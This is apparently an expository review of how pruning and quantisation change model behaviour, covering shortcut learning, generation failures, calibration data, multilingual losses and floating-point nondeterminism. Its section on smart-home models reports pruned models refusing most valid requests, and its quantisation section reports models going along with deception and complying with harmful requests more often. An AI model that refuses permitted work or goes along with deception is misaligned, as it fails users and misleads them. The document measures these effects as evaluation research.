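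A model can do well on MNLI partly through shortcuts, such as checking whether two sentences share many words. HANS includes sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The cat chased the dog" contains the same words as "The dog chased the cat" but does not follow from it. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score about 50% on HANS. The last two columns show results for FEVER, a fact-checking task, and a version of FEVER designed to make shortcuts fail.

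| Model | Weights (millions) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| 20% pruned | 87 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| 60% pruned | 44 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| Small model, not distilled | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

Removing 20% of the weights slightly raised accuracy on MNLI but lowered it by 4.3 points on HANS. With 60% removed, the model was still within a point of the baseline on MNLI, but on HANS it scored only 2.8 points above guessing, compared with 9.8 for the baseline.

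DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, did even worse. Having fewer weights may explain most of the loss, because a model of the same size that Du and colleagues pretrained without distillation scored almost as badly on HANS. That result makes their conclusion that the compression process plays a significant part doubtful.

DistilBERT scored within a point of BERT-base on PAWS, two sets of question pairs with misleadingly similar wording. But BERT-base scored only 48.9% and 34.7% on these sets, so it had little ability for compression to remove.

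Du and colleagues tested whether shortcuts explain the losses by dividing MNLI's ordinary test items into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 16.1 points at 40% pruning and 22.7 points at 85%. Pruned models thus seem to keep the shortcuts and lose the less common patterns that the hard items require. The 85% figure is less reliable because training became unstable above 70% pruning.

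### Pruned models that choose well and write badly

Studies of newer, larger models mostly compare results across different tasks. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed layers from Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The table shows scores in per cent after the removal of either eight attention layers or eight feed-forward layers.

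| Version | MMLU | Average of 5 multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Average of 5 generation tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 69.3 | 48.4 | 22.3 |
| 8 attention layers removed | 62.0 | 69.8 | 36.2 | 13.2 |
| 8 feed-forward layers removed | 59.1 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The model did as well as before on multiple-choice tests after eight attention layers were removed, but its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by a quarter. When eight feed-forward layers were removed instead, it still scored 59.1% on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but could hardly generate a correct answer to anything.

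He and colleagues attribute the difference to the last step of the computation. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampled text is. When the original and pruned models received the same preceding text, pruning a single layer usually left the direction of the score vector almost unchanged but changed the probabilities much more, because the exponential function magnifies small changes. At T = 1, increasing the gap between two scores by 2 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7.4.

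To answer a multiple-choice question, a model compares a few options once, but to write out a solution it must choose hundreds of tokens from its whole vocabulary, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If pruning causes a fatal error at 1% of positions, 99% of one-token answers contain no such error, but only about 13% of 200-token answers do not (0.99²⁰⁰).

This build-up of errors is the more convincing part of the explanation. The softmax function preserves the order of the tokens, so magnified probabilities alone cannot change the text in greedy decoding, where the model always takes the highest-ranked token, although they can affect it when the model samples at random.

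### Broken text and broken arithmetic

Some pruned models fail because they stop producing usable text. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and feed-forward channels from Llama models. On GSM8K, the share of highly repetitive answers, which they marked as degenerate, rose from 0.3% in the unpruned model to 27% at 50% pruning.

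Salim and colleagues argue that much of the lost accuracy is therefore a failure to respond coherently, not a loss of knowledge. But degenerate answers made up only 30% of the failures at that level. The other 70% passed the repetition check and were still wrong. (Some of them may have been nonsense too, because the check detects only repetition.)

Instruction following deteriorated early. With 30% of the structures removed, Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval, a test of compliance with explicit instructions, fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests held up better, staying above half its original level at 50% pruning, but guessing alone accounts for a large part of a multiple-choice score. In a related experiment, average accuracy on MMLU and a set of school science questions fell from 54.5% to about 29% at 50% pruning, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

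Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether further training could restore the performance lost to pruning. They removed a quarter of the layers and trained the pruned model on answers generated by the original. A Llama model recovered to nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63.4% on generation tests. Even when they retrained all its weights on GSM8K's training problems, it reached 51.5% on the test problems, compared with 79.3% before pruning.

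They also gave the models 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer, so that errors had no time to build up. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama still substantially lowered accuracy. Summarisation remained mostly stable when they removed single layers, although it requires many tokens, so the length of the output can't be the whole explanation. Small errors also do more harm in arithmetic, where one wrong digit usually makes the solution wrong, than in summarisation, where a few words can change without ruining the summary.

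### Harder problems and repeated attempts

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether pruned models can still find a correct answer if they get many attempts. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

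where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One of their models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts, of which only a few run for each token. Song and Zheng narrowed these networks by removing channels and did no further training.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy with one attempt | 91.5% | 54.8% |
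| Original answer length (tokens) | 270 | 3,489 |
| Share of original pass@512 left after 10% pruning | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Share of original pass@512 left after 30% pruning | 97.5% | 67.6% |

HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench both test the ability to write computer programs, but LiveCodeBench is harder. At 10% pruning, results on the two tests lead to almost the same conclusion about the effect of pruning. At 30%, the model loses about a third of the LiveCodeBench problems that it could originally solve within 512 attempts, and HumanEval+ results alone don't show this loss.

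Answer length, and not just difficulty, can predict which problems suffer from pruning. Song and Zheng took the LiveCodeBench problems that the original model had solved on every attempt and split them into halves by the length of its answers. After 30% pruning, single-attempt accuracy was 65.0% on the half with shorter answers and 29.9% on the half with longer ones. Each half had only 14 problems, but the pattern also appeared on HumanEval+ and in a second model. Only about 2% of the outputs in the longer-answer half reached the length limit, so truncation can't explain the failures.

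A compressed model can also have a good pass@512 despite a serious loss of single-attempt accuracy. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 512, but is nearly useless to someone who wants one reliable answer. Song and Zheng removed 80% of a model's experts and tested it on a set of competition mathematics problems. The pruned model needed 1,319 attempts per problem to reach the coverage the original reached in 20, and it generated about 60 times as many tokens.

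Removing half the experts did far less harm. Averaged over four tests, the model kept about 100% of its original coverage and 92.8% of its single-attempt accuracy. The model still runs the same number of experts for each token, so expert pruning saves storage but hardly reduces the computation per answer. The percentages for expert pruning and channel pruning are therefore not comparable measures of how much the model has lost.

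### When refusing looks like success

Pruning can also make a model refuse valid requests. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned models that turn spoken requests into commands for lights and other devices, then trained them further on this task. Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of valid requests before pruning and 80.8% after one method removed half of its structure.

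The same pruned model correctly refused 99.9% of impossible requests, such as those for a device that the home does not have. It would score almost perfectly on a safety test containing only impossible requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is easier because a valid command needs the right device and the right value. Across their experiments, pruned models tended to get these details wrong before they got the general type of action wrong.

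Their results for expert pruning agree with those of Song and Zheng. Removing 70% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points. The models in this study had further training on the same kinds of household requests as those in the test, so such a large cut may be safe only for this narrow use.

### Safety behaviour after quantisation

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a 16-bit Qwen3-4B with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions. One 4-bit version used AWQ, which runs calibration data through the model to find the channels with the strongest signals and protects their weights from rounding error. The other used INT4, a simpler format. The table gives results in per cent. On the last two tests, a higher number means worse behaviour.

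| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 71.6 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Follows precise instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Goes along with deception | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

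Another language model judged the written answers in the last four rows. The INT4 model went along with deceptive requests 11 points more often than the original, while its score for following precise instructions barely changed. Checking only truthfulness and instruction-following would not have revealed the problem.

Most of these tests used 300 items, so changes of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance. This applies to all the results for harmful requests, where the 8-bit and AWQ versions complied less often than the original. The rise in deception and the fall on ordinary requests under INT4 are harder to attribute to chance.

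A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, complied with 77.6% of harmful requests under INT4, up from 56.7%. But the share of incoherent, repetitive responses on the same test also rose, from 3.1% to 42%. When asked for an insult, for example, the model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating". Some of the measured increase in compliance may come from such text, which makes the model less useful but not more dangerous.

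The smaller model's results show that the gap between choosing answers and writing them occurs with quantization as well as pruning. Under INT4 quantization, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of social bias fell by 2.6 points and its TruthfulQA score rose by 3, but its accuracy on the programming test HumanEval fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

### The same search in a longer text

Varying the length of the input tests models under shift while keeping the task the same. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) hid pieces of information in texts of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and asked models to retrieve them. They compared 16-bit versions of five Llama and Qwen models with versions in two 8-bit and three 4-bit formats.

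Across all tasks, the 8-bit formats lost less than 1 point on average. The 4-bit formats lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4, the default 4-bit format in some widely used software. On retrieval, the losses grew with the length of the text, reaching an average of up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens, so a test on short texts would have missed most of this loss.

Averages also hide large differences between models. In a version of the retrieval test that covers 26 languages, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4 at the two longer lengths, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. The 8-bit formats also lowered scores in some cases. With 8-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on NoCHA, which tests whether models can tell if claims about entire novels are true.

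Most other losses on NoCHA were smaller, but this is weak evidence that quantised models can still reason about long texts. The 16-bit models averaged only about 30%, where guessing gives 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the way the models encode each token's position accumulate over a long text, but they did not test this directly.

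### Other languages

Testing retrieval in another language also changes the inputs but not the task. In the experiments by Mekala and colleagues, the 4-bit formats lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. NF4 lowered them by 14 points in other languages with plenty of online text and by 8.4 points in languages with little, such as Swahili and Tamil. Losses were larger outside English, but they did not simply increase as training text became scarcer, and they were not consistently larger for languages in non-Latin scripts.

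*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports a more regular pattern, in which languages with poor scores before quantisation generally lost the most. Llama-3.1-8B was quantised to 4 bits with the same software library that provides NF4. Its quality score for translation into English fell by 0.3 points from French, 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam.

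In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used GPTQ to quantise models with fewer than 4 billion weights to 3 bits, and found that perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. He then trained a small correction for each language. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity. They recovered only 17–28% of the accuracy lost on a multilingual version of MMLU, so perplexity may overstate how much the corrections help users.

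*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) reports that some 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 produced no valid answers in certain languages, and that the languages affected depended on the model family.

But compression does not always do extra harm outside English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B with a family of formats that use a calibration text to decide which weights need the most precision. Calibrating on English text did not disproportionately lower scores in other languages, and calibrating on text in those languages did not significantly improve the scores. The model's size may have helped, but size does not reliably prevent the harm, since another Llama with 70 billion weights lost 59 points. The format probably matters too.

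### How calibration data favour one kind of text

Williams and Aletras write the aim of methods that use calibration data as choosing compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W holds the original weights of a layer and X the signals that the calibration text sends into it. If the text hardly uses some input to the layer, errors in the corresponding weights cost almost nothing, even when those weights are essential for another kind of text.

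Suppose a pruning method has to remove one of two weights, 0.3 and 0.5. In the calibration text, their input signals have strengths 10 and 1, so the weights contribute 3.0 and 0.5 to the output. A method like Wanda removes the 0.5 weight because its contribution is six times smaller. If the signals in a new text have strengths 1 and 10 instead, the removed weight would have contributed 5.0 and the remaining one contributes 0.3, so the pruned layer loses almost all of its output.

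Real networks show a milder version of this. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) ranks the neurons in feed-forward layers by importance. Rankings from two calibration samples of the same source had a median correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.62 when one sample came from Wikipedia articles and the other from another standard text collection. Some neurons kept their rank across the two sources, while others moved a long way.

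Williams and Aletras compressed nine models using calibration text from five English sources to measure how the source affects accuracy. When they pruned half the weights of Vicuna-7B with SparseGPT, average accuracy on ten tasks was 52.7% with news articles and 56.3% with filtered web text. Wikipedia was the worst source for eight of the nine models pruned with SparseGPT. With 4-bit quantisation, the source usually changed average accuracy by only a few tenths of a point, probably because rounding changes each weight only slightly, whereas pruning removes many weights entirely.

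These averages can hide much larger effects on individual tasks. Salim and colleagues pruned the same model by 10% using calibration texts from different sources, with only 32 examples from each. The table gives scores in per cent before any recovery training.

| Calibration text | GSM8K | Average of MMLU and science questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 72.3 | 54.5 | 76.4 |
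| Mathematics problems from GSM8K | 70.8 | 51.1 | 70.9 |
| Books | 18.7 | 50.5 | 70.2 |
| Both | 67.5 | 50.8 | 73.5 |

The model calibrated on books scored 52 points lower on GSM8K than the one calibrated on mathematics problems, but less than 1 point lower on the other two measures. Without GSM8K, an evaluator would have judged the two models equivalent. Calibrating on GSM8K and testing only on it would have led to the conclusion that 10% pruning does almost no harm, although the model had lost more than 5 points at following instructions.

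After pruning the model with books, Salim and colleagues tried to recover its accuracy by training it on GSM8K problems with help from a larger teacher model, but its GSM8K score fell slightly, to 15.6%. They ran each configuration only once and used a modest amount of training text, but a difference of 52 points is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

### Choosing better calibration data

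One way to avoid unsuitable calibration text is to have the model generate its own. For each text in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text and let it continue freely. They expected the result to resemble the model's training data, which developers often keep secret.

In 17 of 20 combinations of model and compression method, calibration text written by the model itself worked at least as well as the other synthetic texts Williams and colleagues tried. It did not always beat real text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.8% after SparseGPT pruning with self-written text and 54.8% with ordinary web text. For multilingual models, they also forced each text to begin with a common English word so that the calibration data would match their English tests. Their results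 therefore provide little evidence about how well self-calibration protects other languages.

Matching calibration data to the intended use can help, but it has a downside. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) quantised Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with calibration text in different languages. For Llama with AWQ, calibration text in the test language generally gave the best perplexity. Text in isiXhosa also helped with the related languages Sotho and Zulu.

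The effects on accuracy were less consistent. For Llama with GPTQ, replacing English calibration text with Swahili raised average accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of the same kind as MNLI, from 45.5% to 46.2%, a gain small enough to be chance. The same change lowered average accuracy on the multilingual version of MMLU from 48.9% to 44.3%. A mixture of many languages did better than English on that test, at 50.5%, but this gain is also close to the margin of error.

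Chimoto and colleagues suggest that Swahili text produced too narrow a range of activations, so the quantised model clipped unusual values. This explanation fits static quantisation of activations, but they rounded only the weights and kept the activations at 16 bits. A more likely cause is that GPTQ adjusted the weights to preserve the signals in Swahili text at the expense of other signals.

### Testing on text like the calibration data

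Many compression papers calibrate on Wikipedia text and then report perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. The test passages are new, but they are the same kind of writing used to choose which weights to protect. Williams and Aletras mention earlier work in which GPTQ tended to overfit to its calibration data. Low perplexity on such a test shows that the compressed model still predicts similar text well, but gives little information about how it handles program code, another language or a conversation.

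Testing on a second text collection does not show how a compressed model handles new kinds of text if the compression also used that collection. Liu and colleagues designed their pruning method to work across different kinds of text, and it compares neurons' importance on two collections, WikiText2 and PTB. They then report perplexity on the same two collections. Their seven tests of everyday reasoning are better evidence because calibration did not use them. With half of LLaMA2-7B removed, their method's average accuracy on these tests was 4.9 to 5.7 points higher than that of two existing pruning methods. All seven tests are multiple-choice or similar, so they do not show whether the pruned model can still write a correct solution.

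## Why a deterministic evaluation may not repeat

The comparisons so far treat a model's score as fixed, so they attribute any difference between two scores to the models. In principle this is right. If the weights and inputs stay the same, and the software always takes the highest-ranked answer instead of drawing one at random, every run should give the same output. For a language model, this means greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero. Random seeds then have no effect, because there are no random draws for them to fix.

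In practice, the same model can answer the same questions differently on two such runs. The trouble starts with how computers add.

### A sum that depends on its order

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in floating point, which stores each number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A machine that keeps three significant decimal digits, for example, can get two different sums for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

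BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, so neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding them first gives a total of 1.0078. Adding 1 to either of them first gives a total of 1, because each small number is less than half a step and is rounded away. The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23 digits and gives the same result in both orders here, although other sums still depend on order. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, stores 10 digits but covers a narrower range of magnitudes than BF16.

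Whole numbers don't have this problem, because adding them involves no rounding. A quantised network that multiplies integers should therefore get the same totals regardless of the order of addition, as long as the totals fit in the available bits. But such networks usually do some operations in floating point. If the software converts a model's 4-bit weights back to floating point before multiplying, the model doesn't have this advantage.

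### Batch size and the order of addition

Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time, because the usual kernels combine their partial sums in a planned order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that a common explanation for differing runs, that parallel GPU cores add their results in whatever order they finish, does not apply when a language model generates text.

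The plan depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together. With many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. With few, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add up the parts. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets 1,000. If one core takes the 1,000 and another takes 4 + 4, the total is 1,010.

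On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. The server would repeat itself if it received exactly the same requests in the same groups, but no single user can arrange that. Thinking Machines Lab calls the missing property batch invariance: the result for one request should not depend on how many others share its batch. In a demonstration, they multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. (This is an extreme case, because the products in each sum ran to about a million and largely cancelled, which magnifies rounding errors.)

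Evaluators who run models on their own machines can have the same problem if they change the batch size to fit the available memory. A compressed model needs less memory than its baseline, so an engine that fills the memory automatically may run the compressed model with larger batches.

Stored results can also change the order of addition. Suppose an attention kernel adds up 128 positions of text in four blocks of 32. If the engine has already stored the first 80 positions from an earlier request, and the kernel handles those separately from the other 48, it needs three blocks for the first part and two for the second. The same prompt may then give slightly different numbers the second time.

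### Kernels that always add in the same order

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, they divided the work the same way at all sizes, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. For attention, they fixed the size of the blocks instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 stored positions is then always split into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might split it into four blocks of 250, or into a different number of blocks, depending on how busy the chip is.

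They tested the kernels on Qwen3-235B by giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The ordinary kernels produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

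The new kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into speed, so these figures don't show how small the slowdown could be.

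Another engine, SGLang, gained a deterministic mode built on this work the same month (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM have reduced the slowdown from determinism but are still noticeably slower than the ordinary modes.

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same result only on the same hardware and software. A different GPU or a new version of PyTorch, the library that many engines build on, can change the result. Users of a hosted model have even less control, because the provider may change the model or the machines without changing the model's name. Joshi and colleagues mention that OpenAI warns that outputs may differ slightly over time and supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice such changes.

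### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding errors change the top token as compression does, by closing a small margin. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a BF16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a run with different settings, "have" came first with 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The margin in the first run was almost 6 points, so rounding differences in BF16 are not always tiny.

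One changed token can change the rest of the text, as with the errors that pruning causes, and a longer answer has more tokens that could change. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are therefore more likely to vary between runs than models that reply with a single letter. An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so a changed answer on one picture does not affect the next.

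### One test under twelve settings

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of mathematics competition problems. The first two models are reasoning models.

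| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so the first model's standard deviation of 9.15 points is slightly less than three problems. The number of heads in 30 coin tosses varies by about as much. The figure is also the largest of the 20 standard deviations that Yuan and colleagues report for BF16, which cover four models on five tests. The other 19 lie between 0.40 and 4.60 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the first model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, or about five problems.

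The text of the answers varied much more than the accuracy. In BF16, 99.6% of this model's answers to MATH-500 differed between at least two of the 12 settings, and the first difference came after 65 tokens on average. In FP32, the share was 5.8% in the detailed results and 2.2% in the main text, and the first difference came after more than 1,800 tokens.

Answer length varied too. For the same model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation across settings averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem. An evaluator who measures time per answer could therefore see a large change in speed even if the model produces each token just as fast.

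Smaller batches and one of the two GPU types tended to make token probabilities vary slightly more, but accuracy showed no clear pattern. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the timing of parallel threads, which Thinking Machines Lab rejects as an explanation. Their results can't show whether thread timing contributes, because every comparison changed the hardware or the batch size, and either can change the order of addition by itself.

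### More precision or more runs

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 to anyone who reports a single greedy run, though they say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before it is needed. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and no more than 3.4% of answers differed between settings.

FP32 has a further drawback for compressed models, because it changes the arithmetic being tested. If a model multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations, switching to FP32 would remove the 8-bit multiplication, which is part of what the evaluator wants to test. A model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations can run in FP32, but the evaluation would then test a more precise version than the one people will use.

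Averaging over several sampled answers avoids this. When Yuan and colleagues drew 16 random answers per AIME'24 problem from the first model in the table, using BF16, the standard deviation across six settings was 1.72 points. With 64 answers, it was 0.37. In FP32, the standard deviation with 64 answers was 0.74, so most of the variation at that sample size probably came from the random draws rather than rounding.

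### The same weights in two 16-bit formats

An engine may run the same downloaded model in BF16 or FP16, depending on its default settings. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on the same GPU with greedy decoding. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but 49–100% of outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and test.

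The top of that range reflects more than ordinary rounding. Some Qwen models gave different outputs on every problem, and Du and colleagues found that these models sometimes produced invalid numbers in FP16. A likely reason is that values that fit in BF16 can be too large for FP16.

For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, outputs differed on 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly the same BF16 score at the point where the texts first diverged. Ties are common because BF16 is coarse. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so scores of 20.02 and 20.05 both become 20. FP16 has eight times as many values in that range, so the two scores stay different.

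Disagreement was not more common on longer answers in this study. TinyLlama's outputs matched on 41% of GSM8K problems and on 44% of MATH-500 problems, where the answers were three to four times as long. A likely reason is that near-ties are spread unevenly across problems, so some answers reach one early and others may never reach one.

Many of the differences had no effect on the result. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same text in both formats for only 26.2% of the programming problems, but its programs either passed in both formats or failed in both on 97.6%. The other four problems, out of 164, passed only in FP16, which is too few to show that FP16 is better. (TinyLlama's results agreed on every problem, but it solved almost none.)

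The same Qwen model's answers flipped more often on mathematics. On 100 GSM8K problems, it scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but 19 answers flipped between right and wrong, with 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16. The scores were low partly because the prompts left out the chat format that the model was trained with. Llama-3.2-3B, prompted in its proper chat format, scored 66%, and only 2% of its answers flipped. These were different models, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

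If the baseline runs in BF16 and the compressed model's kernels compute in FP16, some answers will flip between them because of the change in number format.

### Why using FP32 in more places can lower agreement

One result in this study seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Du and colleagues used FP32 for only part of the computation, and extending it to a larger part lowered the agreement between BF16 and FP16. The table shows the share of identical outputs for TinyLlama on 100 GSM8K problems. The output layer, the last step, turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each token.

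| What runs in FP32 | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Output layer, only where the top two scores nearly tie | 63% |
| Output layer, at every token | 60% |
| Output layer and the normalisation step before it | 44% |
| All arithmetic, with weights stored in BF16 and FP16 | 88% |
| All arithmetic, with weights stored in FP32 | 100% |

Recalculating only the near-ties in FP32 corrects many of the decisions that rounding would otherwise change and leaves the rest alone. Using FP32 in more places also changes the numbers at steps where the two runs already agreed. The inputs to these steps still differ because most of the network runs in different formats, so the recalculation can create new disagreements. The wider use of FP32 cancelled most of the gain. With 100 problems, each percentage is uncertain by 9 or 10 points, so agreement was not clearly worse than with no FP32 at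 all.

Yuan and colleagues used FP32 for all the arithmetic, as in the last two rows, and stored the weights in the same format in every run they compared. In the 88% row, one run has weights rounded to BF16 and the other has weights rounded to FP16, so the runs use slightly different models, and more precise arithmetic cannot remove that difference. The two studies agree that using FP32 for all the arithmetic makes runs much more repeatable. The decline in the middle of the table occurs only when part of the arithmetic uses FP32.

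Recalculating near-ties adds less than 4% to the running time, but it isn't a general solution. It didn't help at a batch size of 8. For Qwen2.5-3B, it raised agreement by 3 points on one type of GPU and by 20 on another.

### Different pixels from the same picture

Image models rarely produce long outputs in which a small error can grow, but their inputs go through more processing before they reach the network. Two programs can produce different pixels from the same file.

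The first step is decoding. A JPEG file stores an image as wave patterns, usually with colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and the decoder rebuilds the pixels from these. Decoders differ in how they round values and how they scale the colour up to full resolution. The results usually look identical but can differ slightly in many pixels, especially along sharp edges between colours.

Resizing can make a larger difference. If a row of pixels with brightness 0, 200, 0, 200 is shrunk to half its length, a program that keeps the first pixel of each pair returns 0 and 0 (black), while one that averages each pair returns 100 and 100 (grey). Fine texture in real photographs causes the same problem, though less extremely. Two libraries may both offer "bilinear" resizing when only one of them averages over all the pixels it removes, so the name alone is not enough to identify the method.

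This matters especially for tests with image noise. Averaging four pixels with independent noise halves the noise, so shrinking an image after adding noise makes the test easier than shrinking it before. Pruned networks lost most of their accuracy on noisy images in several of the experiments above. If an evaluator tests the baseline with one resizing program and the pruned network with another, the difference between the programs could look like a change in robustness.

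Generating the corruptions anew for each model also means that the models are tested on different images, since the noise or fog pattern is random. Over 50,000 images, average accuracy would hardly change, but individual answers would, and a count of answer flips would include flips caused by the random patterns. Fixing the random seed helps only if the software draws its random numbers in the same order each time. Loading the images with four parallel processes instead of two, or updating a library, can give each image a different pattern. The files that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved for ImageNet-C avoid this problem, although different programs can still decode them differently.

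Quantisation usually removes tiny differences between activations but sometimes enlarges them. With a scale of 0.10, activations of 0.21 and 0.24 both become 0.2, but 0.249 becomes 0.2 and 0.251 becomes 0.3. A compressed model and its baseline may therefore react differently to a change of decoder.

An evaluator can rule out all these differences by processing the images once, saving the exact pixel values and running both models on them. This isolates the effect of compression but doesn't test the software that will prepare images once the model is deployed. If a phone app decodes and resizes pictures in its own way, the evaluator has to test that separately.

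### The case against enforcing determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that making language models deterministic is the wrong goal, because a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers and a single greedy run shows only one of them. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run produces the same output. Distributional reproducibility means different answers keep appearing with the same frequencies. Semantic stability means the wording may change but the meaning or the task result does not.

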